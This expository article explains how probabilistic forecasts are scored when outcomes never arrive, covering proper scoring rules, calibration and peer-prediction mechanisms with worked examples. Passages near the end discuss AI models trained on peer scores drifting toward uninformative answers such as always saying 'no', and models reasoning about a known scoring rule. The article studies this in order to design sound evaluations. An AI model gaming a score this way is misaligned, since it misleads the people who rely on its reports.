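# Scoring probabilistic forecasts that never resolve

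## How forecasts are scored, and what is missing when no outcome arrives

A probabilistic forecast states how likely something is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a certain bank fails this year. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong. If the day stays dry after a 70% forecast of rain, the forecaster may have misjudged the weather, or the forecast may have been sound and the day one of the three in ten that stay dry. Scoring rules therefore give each forecast a score based on what happened, and people can average these scores over many forecasts. Much of the method comes from meteorology, and it has since spread to public forecasting platforms. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Researchers now grade AI systems in the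 same way.

Every such score takes two inputs, a report and an outcome. The report is the probability the forecaster submits, which may differ from what the forecaster believes. The outcome is what turned out to be true, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Some questions never get an outcome to score forecasts against. A policy that a government rejected has no effects to measure, and nobody alive today will count the deaths over the next hundred years. Since about 2004, economists and computer scientists have proposed many ways to score reports on such questions. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 of these methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. These methods have to replace the outcome, so we first need to know what it does in an ordinary score.

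### Proper scoring rules

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had a practical complaint about the grading of weather forecasts. Forecasters, wrote Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather, and so they hedged. He wanted a score that would give them no reason to. For a yes-or-no question, with q for the report and y for the outcome, the score that carries his name is

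Brier loss = (q − y)²

Lower is better. A report of 1 for something that happens costs 0, and a report of 1 for something that does not happen costs 1. (Brier's own formula adds the same term for the "no" side, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double these. Some later writers flip the sign. Anyone comparing published Brier scores should check which version they have.)

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her Brier score will be (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 with probability 0.7 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 with probability 0.3, so her expected score is 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 to look decisive, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Lower is better, so even before the outcome is known, she expects exaggerating to worsen her score by 0.04. The log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened,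 and higher is better. It also favors the honest report, with an expected score of −0.61 against −0.76.

| Report (belief is 0.7) | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |

A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea to at least 1952, in the work of I. J. Good. A score can seem reasonable and still be improper. For example, under the absolute difference between report and outcome, shown in the last column of the table, a forecaster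 who believes 0.7 does best by reporting 1. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an exercise on the general case, in which absolute error makes 1 the best report for any belief above one half and 0 the best report for any belief below it.

Prize rules can also remove the incentive for honesty that a proper score creates. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the football prediction tournaments run by the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, players in second or third place have good reason to gamble in the last few matches by reporting probabilities they don't believe. MacKay, who was leading in 2010 with a few games to go, switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Honest reporting stays optimal when the reward is proportional to the score and everyone submits in advance.

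Proper scores have a second property, separate from honesty. Write p for the true probability of the event, which nobody knows. The expected Brier loss of a report q then works out as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the unpredictability of the event itself, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is the squared distance between the report and the true probability. If p is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.22 and one who reports 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.25, so the closer forecaster scores better on average, even though no one ever sees p. The log score works the same way but measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows very fast as a report nears 0 or 1 in the wrong direction. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) points out that an organiser can therefore use average scores to rank experts by accuracy.

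The ranking holds in expectation, but chance can reverse it even after many questions. MacKay gives the example of a forecaster who says 0.6 for a series of events that each have a probability of 0.5. Her error adds an average of 0.01 per question to her loss, while chance moves her score on a single question by about 0.1. After 100 questions she has a 16% chance of beating a rival who knows the true probabilities, and after 400 questions a 2% chance. Forecasters also need to be compared on the same questions, because scores depend on how often the events occur. A forecaster who always reports the historical frequency of rain gets a Brier loss of 0.25 where it rains on half of all days, but 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten.

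### Calibration

Many people instead check forecasts for calibration, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. The usual tool is the reliability diagram, which plots how often events occurred against the probability forecasters gave them. Brier published an early version as a table of 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters in that table had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

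Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single question, where the observed frequency is 0 or 1 whatever the forecaster said. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% ten times, the expected number of events is seven, but the standard deviation is about 1.4, so five or nine would not be surprising. With a thousand questions, the observed frequency is typically within a point or two of 70%. But real forecasters spread their forecasts over the whole range of probabilities, so each level gets only a share of the questions. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, sorted one season of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, into 9, 10 and 11 groups, and the three resulting reliability diagrams looked drastically different. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, partly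 addressed the problem with bars, computed by resampling, that show how far the observed frequencies would stray by chance if the forecasts were reliable.

A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier loss of 0.21. A colleague who says 90% on a fifth of the days and 15% on the rest, and sees rain at those rates, is just as well calibrated but has a loss of 0.12. The colleague's forecasts have more of what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, which means they are concentrated closer to definite answers. A proper score reflects both calibration and sharpness, and computing it requires outcomes, as checking calibration does.

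### Late questions and questions that never resolve

Many questions have outcomes that are just slow to arrive. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the best test of an AI forecaster is to pose open questions, wait for the outcomes and then score the forecasts, which can take months or years. Researchers who want results sooner ask a model about events that have already happened, while trying to hide the answers from it. *Hindcast* (2026) does this with old prediction markets. Both methods have problems, but in both cases an outcome exists and a proper score applies. Lehmann advises using the proper score in such cases rather than a substitute, because a forecaster scored against the truth does best by being honest, no matter what anyone else reports. In practice, the choice depends on whether the outcome will arrive while somebody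 can still use the score.

Counterfactual questions have no observable outcome to score against. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government that imposes one never learns how many people would have died without it. If forecasters predict deaths both with and without a mandate, the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored, but Karger and colleagues advise against reading the difference between the two as the effect of masks. Governments tend to impose mandates when an epidemic is going badly, so a forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives might still predict more deaths under a mandate. The forecast that gets scored therefore doesn't answer the policy-maker's question, which is how a mandate would change the number of deaths.

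The outcomes of very distant events come too late for everybody involved. Karger and colleagues give the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Lehmann adds a related case, in which the outcome would be clear but would make the reward worthless. An adviser whose fee is due at the end of the quarter has an incentive to put the firm's risk of bankruptcy at zero, because a bankrupt firm will not pay her. Forecasts of global catastrophe have the same problem on a larger scale.

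Claims about hidden causes are harder to recognise as unresolvable, because evidence about them keeps coming in. Lehmann mentions a police officer reconstructing a crime from eyewitness accounts. Suppose the claim is that two people broke into a house rather than one. The claim is either true or false, and fingerprints and testimony are evidence about it, but nobody can now observe the break-in, and even a confession would only add more evidence. A latent hypothesis is a claim of this kind, about a cause or state that nobody observes but that affects what people do observe.

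Other outcomes could be observed, but doing so costs too much. Liu and colleagues give the example of a published study, where nobody learns whether it would replicate unless a laboratory tries. Checking only some of the questions is a partial solution, since Lehmann notes that a proper score keeps its properties when the organiser does this. If each study has a one-in-ten chance of a replication attempt, and that chance does not depend on the reports, the expected losses in the rain example shrink from 0.21 and 0.25 to 0.021 and 0.025. The honest report still has the lower expected loss, but the difference is so small that the organiser may need to offer larger rewards for forecasters to care about it.

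Other questions are hard to resolve because their terms stay in dispute. Two careful observers can watch the same events and disagree about whether democracy in some country has weakened by 2030. Good drafting helps a great deal. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about real-world events and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. But those questions had definite answers within months. When people want to know about the vague concept itself, a precise definition tends to replace their question with an easier one.

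### What has to stand in for the outcome

The replication example, which Liu and colleagues also use, illustrates two terms that the substitutes share. Suppose several psychologists read the same study and each reports a probability that it would replicate. Before opening it, they all know the journal and give its papers a 40% chance. This shared starting probability is called a common prior. Assuming a common prior means assuming that forecasters begin from the same probabilities and differ only in the evidence they have seen since. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), which proposes one of the methods, calls this assumption applicable in many practical settings. The private evidence each reader then picks up is called a signal. If one reader notices an unusually large sample, and large samples are twice as common among studies that replicate as among those that don't, her probability should rise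 from 40% to about 57%.

A forecaster's peers are the other forecasters, human or model, whose reports the organiser uses to score her. The reference is whatever replaces the missing outcome in the scoring formula. It might be one peer's answer or an average of many.

When a reference replaces the outcome y, a forecaster minimizes her expected Brier loss by reporting her probability for the reference, not for the outcome. Suppose the reference is a peer's yes-or-no answer. A forecaster who believes the study will replicate with probability 0.7, but expects the peer to say yes with probability 0.6, does best by reporting 0.6. Her score now depends on what other forecasters do, so they are playing a game with one another. In an equilibrium of that game, no forecaster can gain by changing only her own reporting strategy. Honest reporting by everyone may be an equilibrium, but if the rule rewards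 agreement, everyone always saying yes may be one too. A method is incentive compatible if honesty is a forecaster's best choice under stated assumptions about the others.

One of the most common of those assumptions is conditional independence, which means that once the outcome is fixed, one forecaster's error does not help predict another's. If the study would fail to replicate and one reader wrongly trusts it, her mistake should not help predict whether the next reader trusts it too. The assumption fails when two readers relied on the same favorable news story, and their agreement then looks like better evidence than it is.

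Methods for scoring forecasts that never resolve differ mainly in what they use in place of the outcome. Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum score a forecaster against peers' answers, and the truth serum also asks each person to predict what the others will say. Reciprocal scoring uses the forecast of a separate panel, and self-resolving markets also rely on other forecasters to settle the question. Surrogate scoring rules start from a noisy label, a yes or no that is sometimes wrong, and correct the score for the label's error rate. For latent hypotheses, organisers can also work out what the hypothesis implies about things people can observe and apply an ordinary proper score to those predictions. The choice of method depends first on whether the organiser wants to reward honest reports or measure their accuracy.

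## Deciding whether the score must reward honesty or measure accuracy

An organiser who knows the outcome doesn't have to choose, because a proper score both rewards honesty and measures accuracy. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) treats these as equivalent definitions of a proper score, since the algebra is the same whether p stands for the forecaster's belief or the true probability. When a peer's answer replaces the outcome, a score can have one property without the other.

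### Paying people to agree

The simplest peer score rewards two people when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built the online ESP game on this idea. Two players see the same image, type words that describe it, and score points when both have typed the same word. Players have labelled more than 100 million images this way. The general method is called output agreement, and it can also give partial credit. For example, if two people transcribe the same recording, their reward can be smaller the more edits it takes to turn one transcript into the other.

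Agreement fails as a test of honesty when events are rare, even though two people who both see the truth will agree. Suppose a published study has a 10% chance of resting on fabricated data. Each reader gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and the readers' errors are independent given the truth.

Consider a reader who sees "yes". Correct "yes" signals make up 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of all cases and false ones 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the study is fabricated with probability 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.308. A peer will therefore also see "yes" with probability 0.308 × 0.8 + 0.692 × 0.2 = 0.385. If the peer answers honestly and a match pays 1, she expects these payments:

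| Her signal | Chance that a peer says "yes" | Expected pay for "yes" | Expected pay for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.615 |
| "no" | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.784 |

A reader scored on matching a peer does best to answer "no" whatever she saw. Two honest readers match 68% of the time, while a reader who always says "no" matches an honest peer 74% of the time and another who always says "no" every time. Always saying "no" is also right more often than answering honestly, 90% of the time against 80%, but the organiser learns nothing from it. Three honest "yes" answers about a study would raise the probability that it was fabricated from 10% to 88%, and the organiser loses that evidence when everyone says "no".

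With signals of this quality, rewarding agreement encourages honest answers only if "yes" is true between 20% and 80% of the time. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, give the general condition that whatever signal a person sees must also be the most likely signal for a peer. They cite earlier evidence that this condition tends to fail when students grade one another, especially when there are many possible grades. The reader's "yes" is still informative, because it raises her estimate of the chance that a peer sees "yes" from 0.26 to 0.385. Peer prediction methods fix output agreement by rewarding that increase.

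In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved that these games always have an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that follows from their common knowledge, whatever the question and however their private information is arranged. Common knowledge is what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because she doubts that her partner knows the species. In the fabrication example, the answer that follows from common knowledge is the 10% base rate.

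A careful player can reach the common-knowledge answer by reasoning alone. Suppose the players report probabilities and lose the squared distance between their reports. An honest player reports 0.308 after a "yes" signal and 0.027 after a "no". A player who saw "yes" and expects an honest peer should report 0.135, the average of those two numbers weighted by 0.385 and 0.615. If she expects her peer to have made the same calculation, she should report 0.106, and one more round brings her to 0.101. Waggoner and Chen proved that when players report an average under this kind of payment, such reasoning always leads to the common-knowledge answer. When players instead report the most likely answer, it can lead to a worse one. In their counterexample, both players end up always giving one answer although the other is true 60% of the time, even when each is privately certain that the answer they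 give is wrong.

Waggoner and Chen also proved that, without assumptions about how people's information is related, no method can guarantee an equilibrium in which people reveal more than common knowledge and have a strict incentive to do so. Suppose one player knows something the others have no information about. Their answers don't vary with it, so no payment computed from those answers can give her a strict reason to reveal it. Anyone choosing a method that tries to draw out more than common knowledge should therefore first check what it assumes about the forecasters' information.

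### Rewarding honesty without measuring accuracy

Suppose an organiser does find a score S(q, r) under which honesty is best, where q is a forecaster's own report and r stands for her peers' reports. Now change it to

S(q, r) + h(r)

where h is any amount computed only from the peers' reports. Her own report has no effect on h, so whichever report was best for her before is still best. But different people have different peers, and h can differ between them.

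The two forecasters in the previous section said 0.6 and 0.9 when the true probability was 0.7, so their expected Brier losses were 0.22 and 0.25. If the organiser adds 0.1 to the loss of anyone whose assigned peer says "yes", and only the first forecaster has such a peer, the losses become 0.32 and 0.25. Both forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, but the less accurate one now ranks first. With a suitable h, the organiser could produce any ranking. Incentive compatibility therefore does not imply statistical validity, the property that a score rises with true accuracy for the forecasters and questions at hand.

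Peer scores contain a good deal of luck because a person's pay depends on who else answered. Burrell and Schoenebeck use the term measurement integrity for the degree to which payments reliably reflect the quality of people's reports. They point out that giving a student an A with 80% probability and an F with 20% is not the same as giving the student a B, even if the average grade is a B.

Burrell and Schoenebeck tested the property by simulating courses in which 500 students each graded four classmates' submissions per assignment and always honestly reported the grade they perceived. The simulation fixed the true grades, so they could compare each student's payments with her actual errors. Most of the published peer prediction methods they tested ranked students worse than simple baselines did. One of the best rankings came from a rule that pays students according to how close their grades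 are to the average of the four grades each submission received, although this rule does not guarantee honesty. Over many assignments, its payments tracked accuracy almost perfectly. Real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University gave noisier results, but the simple rule was again among the best.

### Measuring accuracy without rewarding honesty

The same rule did badly once students tried to exploit it. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated a class of 100, switched one honest student to a different strategy and recorded how her rank changed. Under the distance rule, she could raise her rank by moving each grade she gave halfway toward the usual grade for the course. This worked fairly consistently, however many classmates did the same. If most of the class gave everybody 10 out of 10, she also gained by joining them.

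Forecasts have the same weakness. Suppose an organiser scores forecasters by their squared distance from the median of an expert panel, without telling them. If the experts are good, forecasters nearer the median will usually be more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues tested a similar score on data from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They scored forecasts against the crowd's average forecast, pushed toward 0 or 1 so that an average of 0.70 became 0.84. They then compared 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered many of the same questions. Over 30 questions, the score identified the better forecaster with an estimated probability of 0.73, against 0.82 for a Brier score that used the outcomes. With four questions or fewer, it did slightly better than the Brier score, presumably because a crowd's probability is less noisy than an outcome of 0 or 1.

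Witkowski and colleagues calculated these scores afterwards, so the forecasters could not have aimed at them. Now suppose a forecaster does know the rule. She has evidence that the expert panel lacks and believes the probability is 0.30, but she expects the panel's median to be 0.05 or 0.15, with equal chances. If she reports 0.30, her expected loss is 0.0425. If she reports 0.10, it is 0.0025. In general, with m for the median she expects, her expected loss is

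(q − m)² + the variance of the median

so her best report is m. Her own evidence, which may be the most useful thing she has, never reaches the organiser.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that squared distance from a reference rewards honest forecasts only when the reference equals the true probability on average. They acknowledge that a crowd average will be slightly off in practice, but suggest that forecasters are unlikely to know in which direction. This is less reassuring for a panel of experts who publish their views, since anyone can read those views and estimate their average. Witkowski and colleagues also warn that if an organiser uses such a score to pay forecasters, it has equilibria in which forecasters report dishonestly, as do similar peer prediction methods.

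Some methods do reasonably well on both properties. Burrell and Schoenebeck combined a peer prediction method with a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. One version left students essentially nothing to gain from any of the strategies tested, and mostly ranked them better than output agreement did. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) aims to prove that, in certain settings, a score's measurement integrity is equivalent to its sensitivity, which determines how well it motivates effort. It measures both by the share of answers an organiser would have to check against the truth to do equally well. But motivating effort is a narrower goal than motivating honesty, because a diligent grader may still shift her grades toward the average.

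### Predictors that do not respond to the score

The participants discussed so far choose their reports with the score in mind. An AI model with fixed weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its answers) may not. If it answers a list of questions once and has no information about the grading, it would give the same answers under any scoring rule. An equilibrium theorem compares what a participant earns by reporting honestly with what she would earn by another strategy. Because this model isn't choosing between strategies, the theorem doesn't establish whether a higher score means better answers. The same is true for archived forecasts and for people who never learn that they are being scored. A rule that participants could easily exploit may therefore work well in these cases.

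What has to hold instead is that a more accurate model gets a better expected score. The expectation runs over the actual joint distribution of the models' reports, the reference and the truth, for the kind of question the organiser is asking. For squared distance, simple algebra shows what this requires. On each question, let e be the model's error, meaning its report minus the true probability, and let u be the error of the reference. The average squared distance between model and reference is then

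average of e² + average of u² − 2 × average of (e × u)

The average of e² is the inaccuracy that the organiser wants to measure. The average of u² is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The last term lowers a model's loss when the model errs in the same direction as the reference.

Suppose model A has a typical error of 0.1, model B and the reference each have a typical error of 0.2, and all errors average zero. If the models' errors are uncorrelated with the reference's, A's expected loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 and B's is 0.08, so A correctly ranks first. If B's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the reference's, B's expected loss falls to 0.04 and B ranks first, although it is the worse forecaster. Any correlation above 0.375 reverses the ranking, and models trained on similar text may well share errors to that degree. Conditional independence does not entirely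 remove the problem, because a model and a reference that both lean toward 50% will often err in the same direction even if they share no evidence.

The scoring formula alone therefore can't show that the scores are valid, so the organiser has to test them on questions with known answers. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) did this for 12 AI agents that scored one another. It found a correlation of 0.904 between peer scores and accuracy on one benchmark, but cautions that this does not validate the scores on its open-ended tasks. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a model scores well if its answer helps a separate "expert" model predict the other models' answers. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with one expert and −0.16 with a larger one. The formula was the same in both cases, so a check made with one expert is not evidence that the scores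 are valid with another.

### When a model learns from the score or knows about it

Training a model on a score adjusts its weights toward answers that scored well, so the model comes to behave as if it were pursuing the score. If a developer rewards a model for matching honest readers in the fabrication example, the model averages 0.68 per question by reporting its signal and 0.74 by always saying "no", so training would favor always saying "no". A score that ranks models well before training can therefore stop doing so once models are trained on it.

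Qiu and colleagues concede that their theory of incentive compatibility by itself covers only models trained on the score. Their main theorem shows that if all the models share a common prior, honest answers from everyone form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected payoff. At the honest equilibrium, no model can gain by changing only its own answers. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach that equilibrium from wherever it starts, and it doesn't cover several models changing their answers together.

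A model with fixed weights can also act on a score if the prompt describes the grading or the model works it out. Qiu and colleagues count models that reason about how to maximise their score among those with an incentive to be honest under their method. An organiser can test for this reasoning by asking the same questions with and without a description of the scoring rule. If the answers change, the model is responding to the rule, and the organiser should treat it as strategic. Repeated testing creates a milder form of the problem, because a developer who scores twenty versions of a model and keeps the best one is selecting for whatever raises the score, even if no version was trained on it.

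| Use of the score | Property it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people | Incentive compatibility, preferably with honest reporting paying more than any shared shortcut, such as always answering "no" | A correct ranking of the people paid |
| Ranking people | Statistical validity, and incentive compatibility as well if they know the rule and care about their rank | Incentive compatibility, if they don't know about the score |
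| Evaluating a fixed model | Statistical validity for the models, reference and questions at hand | Incentive compatibility, as long as the model's answers don't depend on the score |
| Training a model | Incentive compatibility, so that training doesn't favor dishonest answers, with fresh checks of accuracy as the model changes | A correct ranking of different models |

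## Scoring one answer against another: peer prediction

In the fabrication example, a reader who sees "yes" raises her estimate of the chance that a peer says "yes" from 0.26 to 0.385. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the peer-prediction method, which bases payments on that change. Its intended uses were product reviews, grant panels and admissions committees, where an organiser can often check an opinion only against other opinions.

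### The 2005 rule

A reader reports only her signal. The organiser uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely a chosen peer is to say "yes" given that report, and then applies a proper scoring rule to this probability, with the peer's answer in place of the outcome:

score = S(g(a), r)

Here a is the reader's answer, g(a) is the probability of a peer's "yes" that follows from it, r is the peer's answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), and S is any proper scoring rule. In the fabrication example, "yes" translates into 0.385 and "no" into 0.216, and under the Brier loss the reader faces these numbers:

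| Her report | Loss if the peer says "yes" | Loss if the peer says "no" | Expected loss if she saw "yes" | Expected loss if she saw "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" (becomes 0.385) | 0.379 | 0.148 | 0.237 | 0.198 |
| "no" (becomes 0.216) | 0.614 | 0.047 | 0.265 | 0.169 |

A reader who saw "yes" expects to lose 0.237 if she reports it and 0.265 if she lies. A reader who saw "no" also does better by being honest. This is because matching a peer's "yes", the rarer answer, lowers the reader's loss by 0.236, while matching a "no" lowers it by only 0.101. She therefore does better by reporting "yes" whenever she puts the probability of a peer's "yes" above 0.30. Under output agreement, the threshold would be 0.50.

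Miller and colleagues illustrate the same effect with the log score. In their example, half of all products are good, and 85% of buyers of good products are satisfied, compared with 45% of buyers of bad ones. A dissatisfied buyer still thinks the next buyer is more likely than not to be satisfied (54%), but she expects a higher score from reporting honestly (−0.69) than from claiming to be satisfied (−0.75). She doesn't have to calculate this herself, as long as she trusts the organiser to do it correctly and expects the next buyer to be honest.

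Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, which means that if the others are honest, anyone who misreports lowers her own expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, a reader's expected score is highest when the organiser uses the probability she actually holds, and the organiser arrives at that probability only if she reports her true signal. The proof requires each signal to imply a different prediction about the peer, a condition they call stochastic relevance and show fails only by numerical coincidence.

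The theorem doesn't guarantee that the honest equilibrium scores better than others. If every reader always says "no", each loses 0.047 per study, compared with an average of 0.187 when everyone is honest, and nobody gains by being the only one to say "yes".

### What the organiser has to know

The organiser needs to know how often one reader's "yes" accompanies another's to convert a "yes" into a probability of 0.385, and readers have to accept that figure, though some disagreement does no harm. If the organiser assumes that 10% of studies are fabricated, a reader still does best by being honest as long as her own estimate is between about 5% and 45%. A reader who thinks the share is 4% gives a peer's "yes" a probability of only 0.286, even when her own honest answer is "yes". That is below the threshold of 0.30, so she expects to score better by reporting "no".

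Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings, which show how readers' answers correlate. The organiser then doesn't need outcomes, but the earlier raters must have been honest without a rule that rewarded honesty. Where people may disagree with the organiser's figures, Miller and colleagues would let them report their own starting probabilities, preferably before they see the item.

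A reader may also know something about her peer that her report leaves out. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who has some idea of how computer scientists will see a proposal. If the panel asks only for her own opinion, the organiser predicts a computer scientist's rating without that knowledge, and she can improve her score by moving her report toward the rating she expects the computer scientist to give. They suggest asking every panelist how good the proposal is from the perspective of each discipline.

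The incentives can be very weak. A reader who skips the study and says "no" has an expected loss of 0.194, only 0.007 more than a reader who reads it and answers honestly. Multiplying every payment by the same constant keeps honesty optimal, and Miller and colleagues use this to compensate for effort. But if reading a study takes $10 worth of a reader's time, the organiser has to pay more than about $1,360 per point. The reader's payment for a single study could then vary by about $770, depending on her answer and her peer's. Averaging her scores against several peers makes the payment steadier, but it can't remove the uncertainty about whether the study is fabricated.

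With three or more readers, the organiser can balance the budget by subtracting from each reader's score the score of another reader whose result the first can't affect. Because the amount subtracted depends only on other people's reports, honesty is still each reader's best strategy, but her payment becomes a worse measure of her accuracy.

Reviews often arrive one at a time, and later readers benefit from seeing earlier answers. The organiser can score each reader against the next one and update the 10% after every answer. But the last reader has no successor, so she has nothing at stake and may answer carelessly. That removes the incentive for the reader before her, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues avoid this by hiding the last few answers until all of them are in, and scoring those readers against one another in a ring.

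### Using other questions to find the base rate

With only two possible answers, the organiser needs to know much less. Suppose the organiser knows only that 26% of answers are "yes", and pays 1/0.26 for a match on "yes" and 1/0.74 for a match on "no". A reader who saw "yes" expects 0.385/0.26 = 1.48 from reporting "yes" and 0.83 from reporting "no". A reader who saw "no" expects 1.06 from reporting "no" and 0.83 from reporting "yes". Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, prove that a payment of this form is strictly proper when the organiser can compare answers with the outcome.

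Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh showed in 2013 that the organiser doesn't need the 26% either, if readers answer several similar questions. Their method rewards a reader for agreeing with her peer on the same question and subtracts agreement between answers to different questions. In its simplest form, a reader's score for question 1 is

(1 if her answer to question 1 matches the peer's answer to question 1) − (1 if her answer to question 1 matches the peer's answer to question 2)

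Answers to unrelated questions can match only by chance, so the subtraction removes the agreement that two people would reach simply because "no" is common. In the fabrication example the averages are:

| What the two readers do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.680 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| One is honest, one always says "no" | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 |
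| Both always say "no" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, one reverses every answer | 0.320 | 0.385 | −0.065 |
| Both reverse every answer | 0.680 | 0.615 | 0.065 |

Always saying "no" still produces the most agreement, but it now scores zero. Honest reporting also has the higher expected score whichever signal a reader saw. A reader who saw "yes" expects 0.385 − 0.26 = 0.125 from reporting "yes" and −0.125 from reporting "no". A reader who saw "no" expects 0.044 from reporting "no" and −0.044 from reporting "yes".

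When honest answers are positively correlated, honest reporting is an equilibrium under this method, and according to Liu and colleagues no other equilibrium gives a higher score. Two readers who reverse their answers score as well as two honest readers, because the organiser cannot tell which label means what. Honesty is not always the best reply, since a reader whose peer reverses every answer loses by being honest and would gain by reversing her own.

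Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, notes that the method needs only two questions but is limited to yes-or-no answers. Like the other methods that use several questions, it assumes that the questions look alike before anyone reads them. It also assumes that each reader's strategy is uniform, meaning that she uses the same rule, possibly a random one, to turn signals into answers on every question. These assumptions remove the need for a common prior, so one reader may think fabrication is rare and another may think it is common, provided both accept that the questions are alike. A batch that mixes respectable and disreputable journals violates the assumption that the questions are alike, because readers could agree by looking only at the journal's name.

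### Correlated agreement

When a question has three or more possible answers, it may be wrong to reward only exact matches. Suppose readers can call a study sound, doubtful or fabricated, and a lenient reader tends to say "doubtful" where a harsh one says "fabricated". The table gives the share of questions on which each pair of honest answers occurs, followed in brackets by the share expected if the two readers' answers were unrelated.

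| Lenient reader | Harsh reader says "sound" | Harsh reader says "doubtful" | Harsh reader says "fabricated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sound" | 46% (36%) | 5% (6%) | 9% (18%) |
| "doubtful" | 10% (18%) | 4% (3%) | 16% (9%) |
| "fabricated" | 4% (6%) | 1% (1%) | 5% (3%) |

Suppose the organiser gives credit only when two readers' answers to the same question match exactly, and subtracts credit when their answers to different questions match exactly. A lenient reader who finds a study doubtful then has an expected score of 0.033 if she says so and 0.233 if she says "fabricated", so she does better to exaggerate.

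Victor Shnayder and colleagues corrected this in 2016 with a method called correlated agreement. It counts two answers as matching if honest readers give that pair more often than they would by chance, and otherwise works like Dasgupta and Ghosh's method. In the table, four pairs qualify: the three exact matches, and the lenient reader's "doubtful" with the harsh reader's "fabricated". When the lenient reader's honest answer is "doubtful", the expected score is now 0.267 for reporting it and 0.233 for reporting "fabricated" instead.

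If the organiser already knows which pairs qualify, two questions are enough to make honest reporting an equilibrium that pays at least as much as any other set of strategies. If the organiser has to learn the pairs from the answers themselves, Kong reports that the guarantee is exact only with infinitely many questions. With finitely many, it holds approximately, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many questions.

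### Paying for information

Correlated agreement treats every qualifying pair alike, however strongly the two answers go together. Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proposed a more general principle, as *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) explains, which is to pay each person the mutual information between her reports and her peer's. Mutual information measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. If p(x, y) is the probability that one reader answers x and the other y, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each answer on its own, then

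I(X; Y) = the sum over all pairs of p(x, y) × log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

This is zero when the answers are unrelated. For two honest readers in the fabrication example, it is 0.0135, using natural logarithms. If one of them reports "no" for half of her "yes" signals, it falls to 0.0056.

No way of altering her signals could have raised it. Write X for a reader's signal, X′ for her report and Y for the peer's report. She produces X′ from X, perhaps with the help of a coin, and has no other access to Y. Adding X′ to X therefore provides no new information about Y, so the two together carry exactly I(X; Y). But together they must carry at least as much as X′ alone, so

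I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

This result is called the data processing inequality. It holds for every such alteration, or "garbling", of the signal, whether she lies, adds noise or merges two answers into one.

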